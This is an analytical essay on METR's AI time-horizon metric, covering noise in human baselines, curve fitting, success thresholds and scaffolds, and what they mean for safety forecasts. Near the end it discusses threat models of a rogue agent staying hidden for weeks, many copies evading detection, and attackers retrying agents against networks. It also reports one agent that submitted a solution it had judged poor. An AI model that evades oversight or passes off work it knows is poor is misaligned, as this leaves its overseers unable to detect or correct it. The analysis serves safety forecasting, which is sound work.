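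For the second correction, called SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), METR added random noise to the human times and fitted the horizons again, repeating this 200 times at each of several noise levels. It then fitted a curve to how the horizon grows with added noise, and extended the curve back to the point where the original noise would be gone. For Opus 4.6, the fitted curve implies that adding as much noise as the data already contain would lengthen the horizon by a little over half, and that removing the existing noise would shorten it by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes.

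METR repeated the exercise using three other methods of fitting the success curve and got adjusted horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The agreement is encouraging, but all four results rely on the same extrapolation into a region with no data. When METR ran simulations that added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon rose by anywhere from 0 to 150%. METR says noise may be inflating the horizon enough to justify a cut of 25 to 40%, but it cannot rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

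According to the same calculation, noise made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. It therefore distorts the trend, making recent progress look too fast. With the SIMEX value for Opus 4.6, the doubling time between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 rises from about 3.4 months to 5.5, while the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 rises only from 4.6 months to 5.0. For a safety case based on inability, this error is safer than one that makes progress look too slow.

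### Carrying the uncertainty through

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on November 29, 2026, recalculated the horizons and the trend under different assumptions about each of three problems with the human times. Each average rests on a small number of attempts, METR discards failures, and the times for tasks that no human completed involve guesswork.

The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% increase would turn four months into 4.4 and add about seven weeks to the 16 months in the earlier example. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is close to one standard deviation of the noise that METR found in single baselines (a factor of about 2.2). If the horizons were 2.3 times too short, the developer in the example would have nearly five months less than the original 16.

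That factor shows what would happen if the human times were that wrong, but it isn't evidence that they are. The effect of failed attempts has a clearer direction. Accounting for them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since a task that some people fail must be longer than the successful times suggest. The 10-hour horizon in the example would become roughly 13 to 15 hours, and the developer would lose between six weeks and a little over two months.

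Counting the baseliners' failures can also change how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than the baseliners. Measured this way, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The difference arises partly because people's success rate also falls on longer tasks. As a model's curve approaches the human one, a small improvement moves their crossing point a long way, and a model that beats people at every length has no finite horizon. The measure would be useful if the baseliners failed because the tasks were beyond their ability. But if Kwa is right that many failed for other reasons, it sets the human standard too low, and the 1.9-month figure is a poor basis for a forecast.

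### If stronger people get the harder tasks

The reanalysis could not check whether stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this. Evaluators would have a reason to match people to tasks this way, since they want the task finished when they pay for a day of someone's time. But stronger baseliners work faster, so the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones.

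Suppose that an average professional supplies the times for the short tasks, while people who work twice as fast supply the times for the long ones. One model can just do tasks that take the average professional an hour, and a model released a year later can do tasks that take the same person 16 hours:

| | Older model's horizon | Newer model's horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the average professional's hours | 1 hour | 16 hours | 3 months |
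| As recorded | 1 hour | 8 hours | 4 months |

The recorded trend is too slow and the latest recorded horizon is too short, so both errors make the danger seem further away than it is. If the danger begins when AI agents can do tasks that take the average professional 160 hours, the recorded figures put it more than 17 months away rather than the real 10. A developer who needs 12 months to build safeguards would think it had five months to spare, but would finish two months late.

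The error's effect on forecasts depends on whether the skill gap keeps growing with task length. If every task above a certain length is timed using people who are twice as fast, later horizons are all too short by the same factor, and the trend measured among those later models is correct. If each longer group of tasks is timed using even faster people, the measured trend continues to understate growth.

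Assigning people to tasks at random would not fully solve the problem, because METR uses only the times from successful attempts. Nearly everyone can finish an easy task, but sometimes only the most skilled people can finish a hard one, so only their times count. Data on how fast each baseliner was on other tasks would help separate the person's speed from the task's length. Without such data, ErnestScribbler's finding of a stable doubling time holds only if the people who supplied the times for easy and hard tasks were about equally skilled.

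### Newcomers and maintainers

Familiarity with the code can matter far more than any of these differences. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintain it. The agents performed as METR would expect from the contractors' times, but worse than it would expect from the maintainers' times.

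A job that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could therefore take a contractor from about an hour and a half to six hours, and an agent with a two-hour horizon might well fail it. METR measures horizons by how long tasks take newcomers, so a maintainer who reads them as their own hours will expect too much of the agent.

The same confusion can affect the danger threshold in a safety forecast. If the example's 160-hour threshold was set with someone who already knows the network in mind, a newcomer might need five times as long, or 800 hours. An agent with a 10-hour horizon would then reach the threshold in about 25 months instead of 16. The mistake makes the forecast too early, which is the safer direction. However, the figure of 5 to 18 times comes from a few changes to one organisation's code, and the gap may be smaller for long jobs, where newcomers spend a smaller share of their time learning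 the code.

A gap that narrows as tasks get longer could also explain why horizons grew faster on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, than on METR's own tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems from large open-source software projects. Kwa and colleagues used published scores on it to calculate horizons for models from late 2023 through 2024. These horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. At the faster rate, an agent's horizon would grow from 10 hours to 160 in about nine months, and at the slower rate in about 19.

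The two sets of human times mean different things. On SWE-bench Verified, annotators estimated how long a problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code. Kwa and colleagues suggest that these estimates may understate a contractor's time most on the easy problems.

Suppose a newcomer needs half an hour to find the relevant code, whatever the problem. A 5-minute fix then takes the newcomer 35 minutes, and a 4-hour fix takes 4.5 hours. If models progress from the 5-minute fix to the 4-hour fix in a year, their horizon doubles every 2.1 months when measured in the annotators' hours, but every 4.1 months when measured in the newcomer's. These doubling times differ by about a factor of two, as do 70 and 143 days.

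The explanation is plausible, and an error of this kind could be large enough to account for the whole difference. But Kwa and colleagues offer it only as a possibility, and they did not time contractors on the SWE-bench problems. In a comment at Transformer, which published his essay, Witkin notes that many of the human times used to calculate horizons on other benchmarks are also annotators' guesses. An exponential trend on such a benchmark is some evidence that METR's tasks are not unique, but its doubling time is weak evidence about METR's doubling time until someone has timed the same kind of people on both sets of tasks.

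## The curve that turns passes and failures into a horizon

Agents fail some short tasks and solve some long ones, so their passes and failures don't determine a horizon by themselves. The horizon also depends on the shape of the curve that METR fits to them. That shape is an assumption, and choosing a different one can change the horizon by a third for the newest models.

### METR's success curve

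METR models an agent's chance of success on a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and METR estimates h and β separately for each agent. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and it turns zero into 50%. The expression inside σ is zero when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

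The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With natural logarithms, the odds are (h ÷ t) raised to the power β. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1. Its odds are even on a two-hour task, 1 to 2 on a four-hour task (a 33% chance) and 2 to 1 on a one-hour task (67%). With a slope of 0.5, the task would have to be four times as long to halve the odds.

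METR chooses h and β by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed results most probable. It maximises the sum over all tasks of w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)), where S is the share of attempts that the agent passed and w is the task's weight, based on the size of its family. The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so a single result that is almost impossible under a given curve greatly lowers that curve's total.

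### A fit with five tasks

Suppose a suite has five unrelated, equally weighted tasks, and an agent attempts each one eight times. The table shows the curve fitted to one set of results, and the curve fitted when the only change is that the agent fails the one-minute task once.

| Task length | Passes out of 8 | Fitted chance | Passes with one slip | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8 | 99.9% | 7 | 97% |
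| 15 minutes | 8 | 98% | 8 | 90% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 92% | 7 | 81% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 72% | 6 | 68% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 38% | 3 | 51% |
| **50% horizon** | | **9.9 hours** | | **16.8 hours** |

The agent did worse the second time, but its horizon grew by 70%. Under the first curve, the chance of failing a one-minute task is only about 1 in 900, so a failure in eight attempts is very unlikely. A flatter curve makes that failure more likely, so the fitted slope drops from 1.06 to 0.52.

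The horizon rises because the best-fitting curve always predicts the same weighted total of passes as the agent achieved. The flatter curve predicts too few passes on the tasks between 15 minutes and four hours, so it must predict too many on the 16-hour task to match that total.

In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) warned that one or two extra successes on long tasks could raise a model's horizon considerably. In this example, one extra pass on the 16-hour task raises the horizon from 9.9 to 14.5 hours, a smaller change than the careless mistake on the one-minute task causes.

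### Short tasks and Opus 4.6

A single slip matters far less in a suite of 228 tasks, but the same effect appears in METR's data. In its March 2026 analysis, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's result to a pass on every attempt at a task under 15 minutes. This improved the results, yet the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

The same change did not substantially lower any other model's horizon. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is more sensitive because it is closest to the suite's ceiling, where the short tasks have more influence on the curve.

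The failures on short tasks are real, and they matter to anyone who needs a reliable agent. But occasional failures on five-minute tasks are weak evidence about whether Opus 4.6 can complete a 12-hour one. For judging its ability on long tasks, 9 hours is probably the more accurate estimate.

Kwa and colleagues had already noticed a related mismatch in the original data. Success rates drop suddenly between the SWAA tasks, which take less than a minute, and the longer HCAST tasks. A smooth curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit such a drop.

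### The correction of March 2026

Until March 3, 2026, METR's fitting procedure also contained a mistake that made every curve too flat. METR multiplied the log-likelihood by 10, subtracted β² as a penalty on steep curves, and maximised the result. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularisation, to keep estimates from taking extreme values when data are scarce, but METR saw no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero here.

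The penalty flattened the curve, which raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. A strong model passes most of the suite, so a flatter curve predicts too few passes on easy tasks, and the horizon has to rise to compensate. A weak model fails most of the suite, so a flatter curve predicts too many passes on hard tasks, and the horizon has to fall. METR made the penalty negligible by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

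The mistake therefore distorted the trend, making progress look too fast. But if horizons double every four months, even a 20% cut to the horizon estimate delays a forecast by less than six weeks.

Kwa and colleagues checked in 2025 whether regularisation affected the trend and found that it made little difference, a reasonable conclusion when the best models had horizons of an hour or two. By early 2026, regularisation had a visible effect because even the expanded suite was "nearly saturated", according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so a robustness check on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

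### Other curves

METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. Several of them make failures on easy tasks less surprising, so that those failures don't flatten the whole curve:

- A reliability ceiling multiplies every predicted chance of success by 0.995. METR based the figure loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. In the five-task example, it would raise the first curve's chance of failing the one-minute task from 1 in 900 to about 1 in 160.
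- A Cauchy curve approaches 100% much more slowly than the logistic curve as tasks get shorter, so it always leaves a fair chance of failure on easy tasks.
- A least-squares fit minimises the squared gap between predicted and observed success rates. No single result can count for much, because the gap is never larger than 1.

METR also fitted a Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis and treats failure like a death. Another version, the fixed-slope model, gives every agent the same β but its own h. The remaining methods, including splines and local regression, assume little about the curve's shape. They estimate success at a given length mainly from tasks of similar length, so a failed one-minute task has little effect on the estimate at ten hours. But they need enough long tasks. When METR added noise to the task lengths, the local regression sometimes never crossed 50%.

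For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods give 50% horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about 2. METR's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 11 hours with the reliability ceiling or the Weibull curve, and about 8.4 hours with the fixed slope. Most of the alternatives give recent models 50% horizons that are shorter than those from METR's standard curve, by up to 35%. Models other than Opus 4.6 are generally less sensitive to the choice of method.

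The fixed-slope result would remove much of the apparent acceleration in early 2026. If the earlier horizons stay unchanged, a horizon of 8.4 hours for Opus 4.6 raises the doubling time since GPT-5 from 3.4 months to about 4.9 months, the same as the doubling time since GPT-4. GPT-5's horizon would probably change a little too, but the case for a recent speed-up should not depend on Opus 4.6's slope.

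The shape of the curve matters less for the longer-term trend. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, a reanalysis on a personal website, argues that the logistic curve is symmetric but real success curves need not be. It refits 18 frontier models with isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer, and still finds a doubling time of about four months.

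A different set of problems gives a similar result. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) fits two curves to AI attempts at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One is METR's logistic curve. In the other, simpler curve, each extra hour of human time multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. For GPT-5.4, the best-covered model, the logistic curve reaches a 50% chance of success at 4.3 hours and the simpler curve at 4.1 hours.

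That agreement is weak evidence that either number is precise. Only three or four of the 50 problems take longer than the horizons of the strongest models. The simpler curve also requires the analyst to group problems by length, and changing the number of groups from five to eight raises GPT-5.4's result from 3.8 to 5.0 hours.

### Testing the curves on unseen tasks

A flexible curve can match the data closely by fitting noise in the sample. METR therefore used leave-one-family-out cross-validation to test how well each curve predicts results it was not fitted to. For each combination of model and task family, METR removed the model's attempts at that family, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the missing results. This took roughly 1,600 fits per curve. METR removed whole families because a curve could otherwise do well on a task because it had been fitted to the model's results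 on a nearly identical one.

The fixed-slope curve predicted best on both squared error and likelihood. METR had started by pulling each agent's slope towards the average, and predictions kept improving the more strongly it did this, with a fixed slope as the limit. So some regularisation helps, as long as it pulls slopes towards their average rather than towards zero.

A common slope probably works better because one agent's results contain little information about its own slope. Only tasks where success is uncertain show how fast the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and a few odd results on very short tasks can distort the estimate. Pooling the agents averages out such results. A common slope ignores any real differences between agents, but the resulting error seems to be smaller than the error from estimating those differences badly.

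Fithian and Drew Nguyen, both statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found the same thing with a different test. They compared the curves on 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the common slope scored better than METR's separate slopes on 11.

This is a good reason to prefer the common slope, and therefore a horizon for Opus 4.6 nearer to 8 hours than 12. But it doesn't settle the question, because cross-validation measures how well a curve predicts across the whole suite, and most tasks in the suite are far shorter than eight hours. A curve could predict those tasks best and still be wrong about the few long ones that determine the newest horizons.

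### From human time to difficulty for AI

All the logistic versions assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen tested this using item-response theory, a branch of test statistics that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. A task that only the strongest AI systems solve gets a high difficulty, however long it takes people. The analyst can then plot difficulty against the logarithm of human time and check whether the points lie on a straight line.

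Fithian and Nguyen built two models, both with a common slope. The first replaces log t in METR's formula with f(log t), where f is a smooth curve that can bend but never fall. This curve converts human time into difficulty for AI, and all 26 AI systems share it. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one for each agent, and they predicted no better than the fixed-slope curve.

The second model also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. A task's difficulty is f(log t) plus two random amounts, one shared by its task family and one specific to the task. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to have the same result. When one AI system attempts a task several times, the attempts all pass or all fail in 83% of cases, whereas METR's curve would imply about 60% if the attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task are therefore much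 less informative than single attempts at eight different tasks.

Both models predicted unseen task families better than the fixed-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from six GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes on METR's scale. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the study gives little reason to revise the latest horizons.

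Between 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve is flat, a small gain in ability can produce a large jump in the horizon. For example, an agent that solves 52% of 2-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks has a horizon of about 8 minutes. If it improves by two percentage points at every length, its horizon rises to 30 minutes.

### Reading past speed-ups

Steady progress in ability can therefore look like a burst of progress in the horizon. Suppose that AI ability grows at a constant pace, and that this doubles the horizon every five months outside the flat range and every month inside it:

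| Horizon grows from | Doublings | Time taken | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 minutes | 1 | 5 months | 5 months |
| 2 to 30 minutes | 3.9 | 3.9 months | 1 month |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 2 | 10 months | 5 months |
| Whole period | 6.9 | 18.9 months | 2.7 months |

A forecaster who used the average for the whole period would expect a 160-hour horizon about 17 months after the 2-hour one, but it would take almost 32 months. The forecaster would also see an apparent slowdown once the horizon left the flat range, although the pace of progress had not changed.

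METR's own chart seems to be largely free of this distortion. Fithian and Nguyen also calculated an ability score for each system, which does not depend on converting difficulty back into human time. After they stretched and shifted these scores to fit METR's scale, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Fithian and Nguyen's improved horizons did. METR assumes a straight line through the flat range, so its horizons there measure ability accurately even though they are inaccurate as horizons.

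The flat range therefore explains less of the recorded growth in 2023 and 2024 than it first appears to. If it had caused the acceleration since 2024, METR's horizons would have diverged from the ability scores, and they mostly haven't. A close match over such a wide range still allows differences between neighbouring models, so the evidence is weaker for a speed-up lasting a few months than for the trend over several years.

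Fithian and Nguyen's horizons are more accurate but, if anything, riskier to extrapolate, because they show the burst that METR's chart smooths out. The ability scores avoid that problem but have no natural unit. A forecaster can use them to check whether progress is speeding up, but must convert them back into human time to compare them with a danger threshold of 160 hours.

For long tasks, that conversion is a guess. Fithian and Nguyen's data stop at 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer tasks should continue the straight line. There could be another flat range or a steep one. The flat range they found covers a 15-fold increase in human time. If a similar one began at 16 hours, it would extend to 240 hours and include the 160-hour threshold in the earlier example. A developer who expected to have 13 months at four months per doubling could have only three or four months, even if the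 pace of AI progress did not change.

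## The choice of success threshold

METR's main chart shows horizons at 50% success, but the curve it fits for each agent gives a task length for any other success rate. The choice of success rate makes a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6's curve gives a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%.

### The horizon at any success rate

On METR's curve, an agent's odds of success on a task of length t are (h ÷ t) to the power β, where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. A success rate of p means odds of p ÷ (1 − p). Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the horizon at rate p:

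t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At a 50% threshold, the term in brackets is 1, so the slope β has no effect and t equals h. At 80%, the term is ¼, so the horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a flatter slope it is even shorter.

For Opus 4.6, METR's March 2026 figures put the 50% horizon at 719 minutes and imply an 80% horizon of about 70. A ratio of just over 10 requires a slope of about 0.6. The fixed-slope version of the curve, which predicted unseen tasks best, implies a slope of about 0.84. Here is what the formula gives for each:

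| Success rate | Horizon with a slope of 0.6 | Horizon with the fixed slope |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 19 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 96 minutes |
| 50% | 12 hours | 8.4 hours |
| 20% | 123 hours | 44 hours |
| 10% | 480 hours | 115 hours |

The two curves differ by a factor of about 1.4 at the 50% and 80% success thresholds, but by a factor of four at 10% and more than six at 99%. The 10% figures are extrapolated, because no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours.

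The suite has some tasks that take a few seconds to a few minutes, but far too few to measure a 99% horizon. An agent would have to pass about 300 unrelated tasks of similar length without failing before an evaluator could be 95% confident that its success rate was at least 99%. METR gives this shortage as one reason for not publishing 99% horizons. Another is that a few broken tasks would invalidate the result. If 2% of the tasks are impossible, an agent that passes all the others scores only 98% and has no 99% horizon.

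### How well the data determine the 80% horizon

METR publishes 80% horizons. For the newest models, these have the advantage of falling well within the suite's range of task lengths, but they depend directly on the slope of the fitted curve, which the data determine poorly. According to METR, reasonable alternative curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. Ignoring Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes almost doubles its 80% horizon, to more than two hours. Using only the private tasks instead lowers it to about 51 minutes.

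Errors in the human times also lower the 80% horizon. If a four-hour task is labeled as a one-hour task, an agent's failure on it counts as a failure at one hour, and only a few such failures are enough to push the success rate at one hour below 80%. METR thinks 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer for this reason, but cannot rule out anything from no change to 50% longer. The bias affects both old and new models, so it mostly changes the level of the trend rather than its slope.

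An 80% horizon can also refer to either the success rate on a task of typical difficulty or the success rate on a task picked at random. Suppose an agent always solves 70% of one-hour tasks and never solves the rest. Its success rate is 100% on a typical one-hour task but 70% on a random one, so one hour is within its 80% horizon by the first definition and beyond it by the second. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points to a statistical model in which the choice of definition changes the 80% horizon by a factor of about ten. METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so its figure is closer to the second definition. An evaluator also needs the random-task rate to predict how an agent will do on unfamiliar work.

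### Whether the 50% and 80% trends are parallel

The 80% horizon is 2 ÷ β doublings below the 50% horizon, where β is the slope, so the gap is two doublings with a slope of 1 and 3.3 with a slope of 0.6. If every agent has the same slope, the two trend lines are parallel, and moving from 50% to 80% delays a forecast by a fixed amount. If horizons double every four months, that delay is 8 months with a slope of 1 and 13 months with a slope of 0.6. The doubling time depends on the threshold only if slopes drift from one generation of models to the next.

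The slopes of the models' success curves did not drift much in the original data. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, later fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons and got a doubling time of 4.2 months. METR's 50% figure for models released since 2023 is almost the same, at 131 days (4.3 months), although the two fits may not cover the same models.

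For the strongest models on TH1.1, however, the 80% horizon appears to have grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. Zhao refitted METR's curve to the ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. The fitted slopes imply an 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon for the seven models with 50% horizons under six hours, and seven to ten times shorter for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizons are longer. Between o3 and Opus 4.6, the fitted 50% horizon grew 3.5-fold, while the 80% horizon grew only about 1.7-fold.

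Three slopes are too few to establish a trend, and the three newest models are also the closest to the suite's ceiling, where slopes are least reliable. The length of task these models can sometimes complete may still have grown faster than the length they can complete consistently.

Data from outside METR's suite raise the same possibility. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for coding agents on the company's own research tasks. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the middle of each range puts the 50% horizon at about 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, because the October curve is flatter.

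This could help explain why Naam, who measures OpenAI's internal progress at the 80% threshold, finds much slower growth than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But small changes in the data can greatly change a curve drawn through only two points. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, more than twice as long, even though the agents had done worse.

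### Success as survival

Another way to convert between success rates is to assume that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. According to Zhao, the philosopher Toby Ord observed in 2025 that this simple assumption explained Kwa and colleagues' data well. The 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

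Under this rule, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, that would be nearly four hours, more than three times the 80% horizon from METR's curve, so the rule seems to overestimate the model's reliability.

Later analyses modelled the chance of success on a task of length t with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t ÷ s)^κ), where s sets the scale and κ the shape. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant risk of failure, and a κ below 1 gives a risk that falls as the task goes on. In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord then revised his view and concluded that agents' risk of failure declines during a task. If so, an agent that had already worked for a week would be less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in its first.

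Zhao shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion. For example, an agent might face two kinds of task, equally common at every length. Its risk is constant on both, but its half-life is 10 hours on one kind and 1 hour on the other. Overall, it succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks and 56% of two-hour tasks, so its success rate at two hours is 78% of its rate at one hour. Its success rate at ten hours is 93% of its rate at nine. The risk seems to fall only because almost all of the agent's successes at nine hours are on the easier kind of task.

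More generally, Zhao proves that a METR-style curve with a slope below 1 is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Measuring the curve more precisely therefore cannot show which of the three is happening.

Repeated runs can show whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. Two runs of a one-hour task expose the agent to two hours of risk in total. If the risk is constant, the chance that both succeed must equal the chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task (56% for both in the example). If the risk rises during a task, the two short runs are more likely to both succeed, because neither reaches the riskier second hour. If it falls, the single long run is more likely to succeed.

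Zhao applied this test to METR's public records of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. On TH1, the risk seemed to rise for all five of the strongest models. On TH1.1, it seemed to rise for nine of the ten strongest in the main analysis, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

The argument about what the curve cannot show is convincing, but the evidence for a rising risk is much weaker. That evidence depends on the assumption that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for another hour. METR's data cannot be used to test this assumption because each task has only one length. The results would be the same if longer tasks were harder for agents than their human times suggest.

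### Which threshold fits which danger

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the excitement about Claude Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and that METR's chart at that level "does not address reliable performance". He accepts that the 80% chart has the same general shape, but stresses that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising.

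METR expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar because the trends at 50% and 80% are. This is weaker support than it seems, because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve. Parallel trends at 50% and 80% show only that the curve's slope has been stable, and extending them to higher success rates relies on the curve's assumed shape. Marcus is right that the 99% trend is unmeasured.

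For safety, though, high reliability is not always the right standard. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out catastrophic harm from a system that completes month-long tasks only half the time. The earlier example had a 50% horizon of 10 hours, a danger that begins at 160 hours, and a doubling every four months. This is how long the developer has if the danger requires other success rates:

| Success rate needed at 160 hours | Time left with a slope of 1 | Time left with a slope of 0.6 |
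|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months | None |
| 50% | 16 months | 16 months |
| 80% | 24 months | 29 months |
| 99% | 43 months | 60 months |

The choice of success rate can therefore matter more than any of the doubling-time errors described in earlier sections. It matters most at the success rates where the slope, and so the forecast, is least certain.

An attacker who can try again needs only a low success rate per attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a 10% success rate, seven attempts give a better than even chance and 22 give 90%. With a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 10-hour horizon already succeeds on 16% of 160-hour tasks, so four independent attempts would give an even chance. A developer who relied on the 50% horizon would believe this danger was still 16 months away.

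Attempts at the same task are usually far from independent, however. Near its horizon, GPT-5 always failed about a third of METR's tasks, and no number of retries would help with those. Suppose it also always passes a third and has an even chance on the rest:

| Attempts | At least one success if attempts are independent | At least one success for GPT-5 on these assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
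| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% |

The same dependence makes agents more consistent than their success rates suggest. Zhao cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's finding that requiring an agent to succeed in all four of four runs shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 2.4 on average. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard for the agent, METR's curve with a slope of 1 or less would imply a factor of more than five.

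How much retrying helps an attacker therefore depends on the choice of targets. An attacker who must break into one particular network gains little from repeating an attack the agent cannot carry out, but if any of a hundred networks will do, the attacker can move on until the agent finds one it can break into, and even a low success rate is dangerous. Retrying also helps less if a failed attempt sets off an alarm or leads the defender to repair the weakness, since the next attempt is then less likely to succeed.

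An agent that has to act unnoticed for weeks needs much higher reliability. To have a 50% chance of staying unnoticed for 30 days, it needs about a 97.7% chance of getting through each day, if the days are equally risky and independent. METR's tasks do not directly measure this kind of reliability. An agent can make a mistake on a METR task, fix it and still pass, because only the result counts, whereas a single visible mistake could expose a hidden agent. A long 50% horizon is therefore weak evidence that an agent can stay hidden, and Marcus's objection applies fully here.

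A developer should still be careful about treating this unreliability as protection. If a thousand copies of an agent each had a 1% chance of staying hidden for a month, on average about ten would succeed, and one might be enough to cause harm. The developer's best hope would then be that catching the first copies leads someone to look for the rest.

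## How the agent is run and scored

A time horizon describes a language model together with the scaffold that gives it tools, the budget that limits how long it can work, and the rule for what counts as a pass. METR first tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main suite, with limits on time and tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Afterwards, METR checks whether the agent cheated and whether its token budget was large enough.

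### Scaffolds

When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running agents, to Inspect, an open-source framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). To isolate the effect of the software, METR compared five models on the TH1 tasks under both systems:

| Model | Horizon under Vivaria | Horizon under Inspect | Change | Significant difference in scores |
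|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | −35% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | +5% | No |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | −17% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | +34% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | −7% | No |

METR compared each model's scores task by task to test for significance. Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by 42 minutes, but its scores did not differ significantly, so chance variation between runs may be enough to move a horizon by a third. METR thinks the scaffold and its prompts did somewhat affect GPT-4o and o3. But on the new suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect.

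Some horizons rose and others fell after the change of software, and the effect on the trend was small. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, a span of about 18 months, the horizon doubled every 113 days under Vivaria and every 102 days under Inspect.

A more serious worry is that METR's scaffolds are too simple. Anthropic and OpenAI tune their coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, to their own models. METR (2026) tested whether these tools lengthen the horizon. For Opus 4.5, it compared Claude Code with ReAct, a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. For GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step, rates them and carries out the best.

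Neither Claude Code nor Codex made a significant difference. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. One likely reason is that people normally supervise these tools as they work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but still submitted it.

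This is decent evidence that METR did not badly underestimate the models of 2025, but it covers only two models, and METR says its versions of both tools were still unpolished. If a better scaffold would double every model's horizon, METR's estimates are too low but their growth rate is unaffected. If newer models would gain more from it than older ones, the true trend is also faster than the measured one.

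### Token budgets

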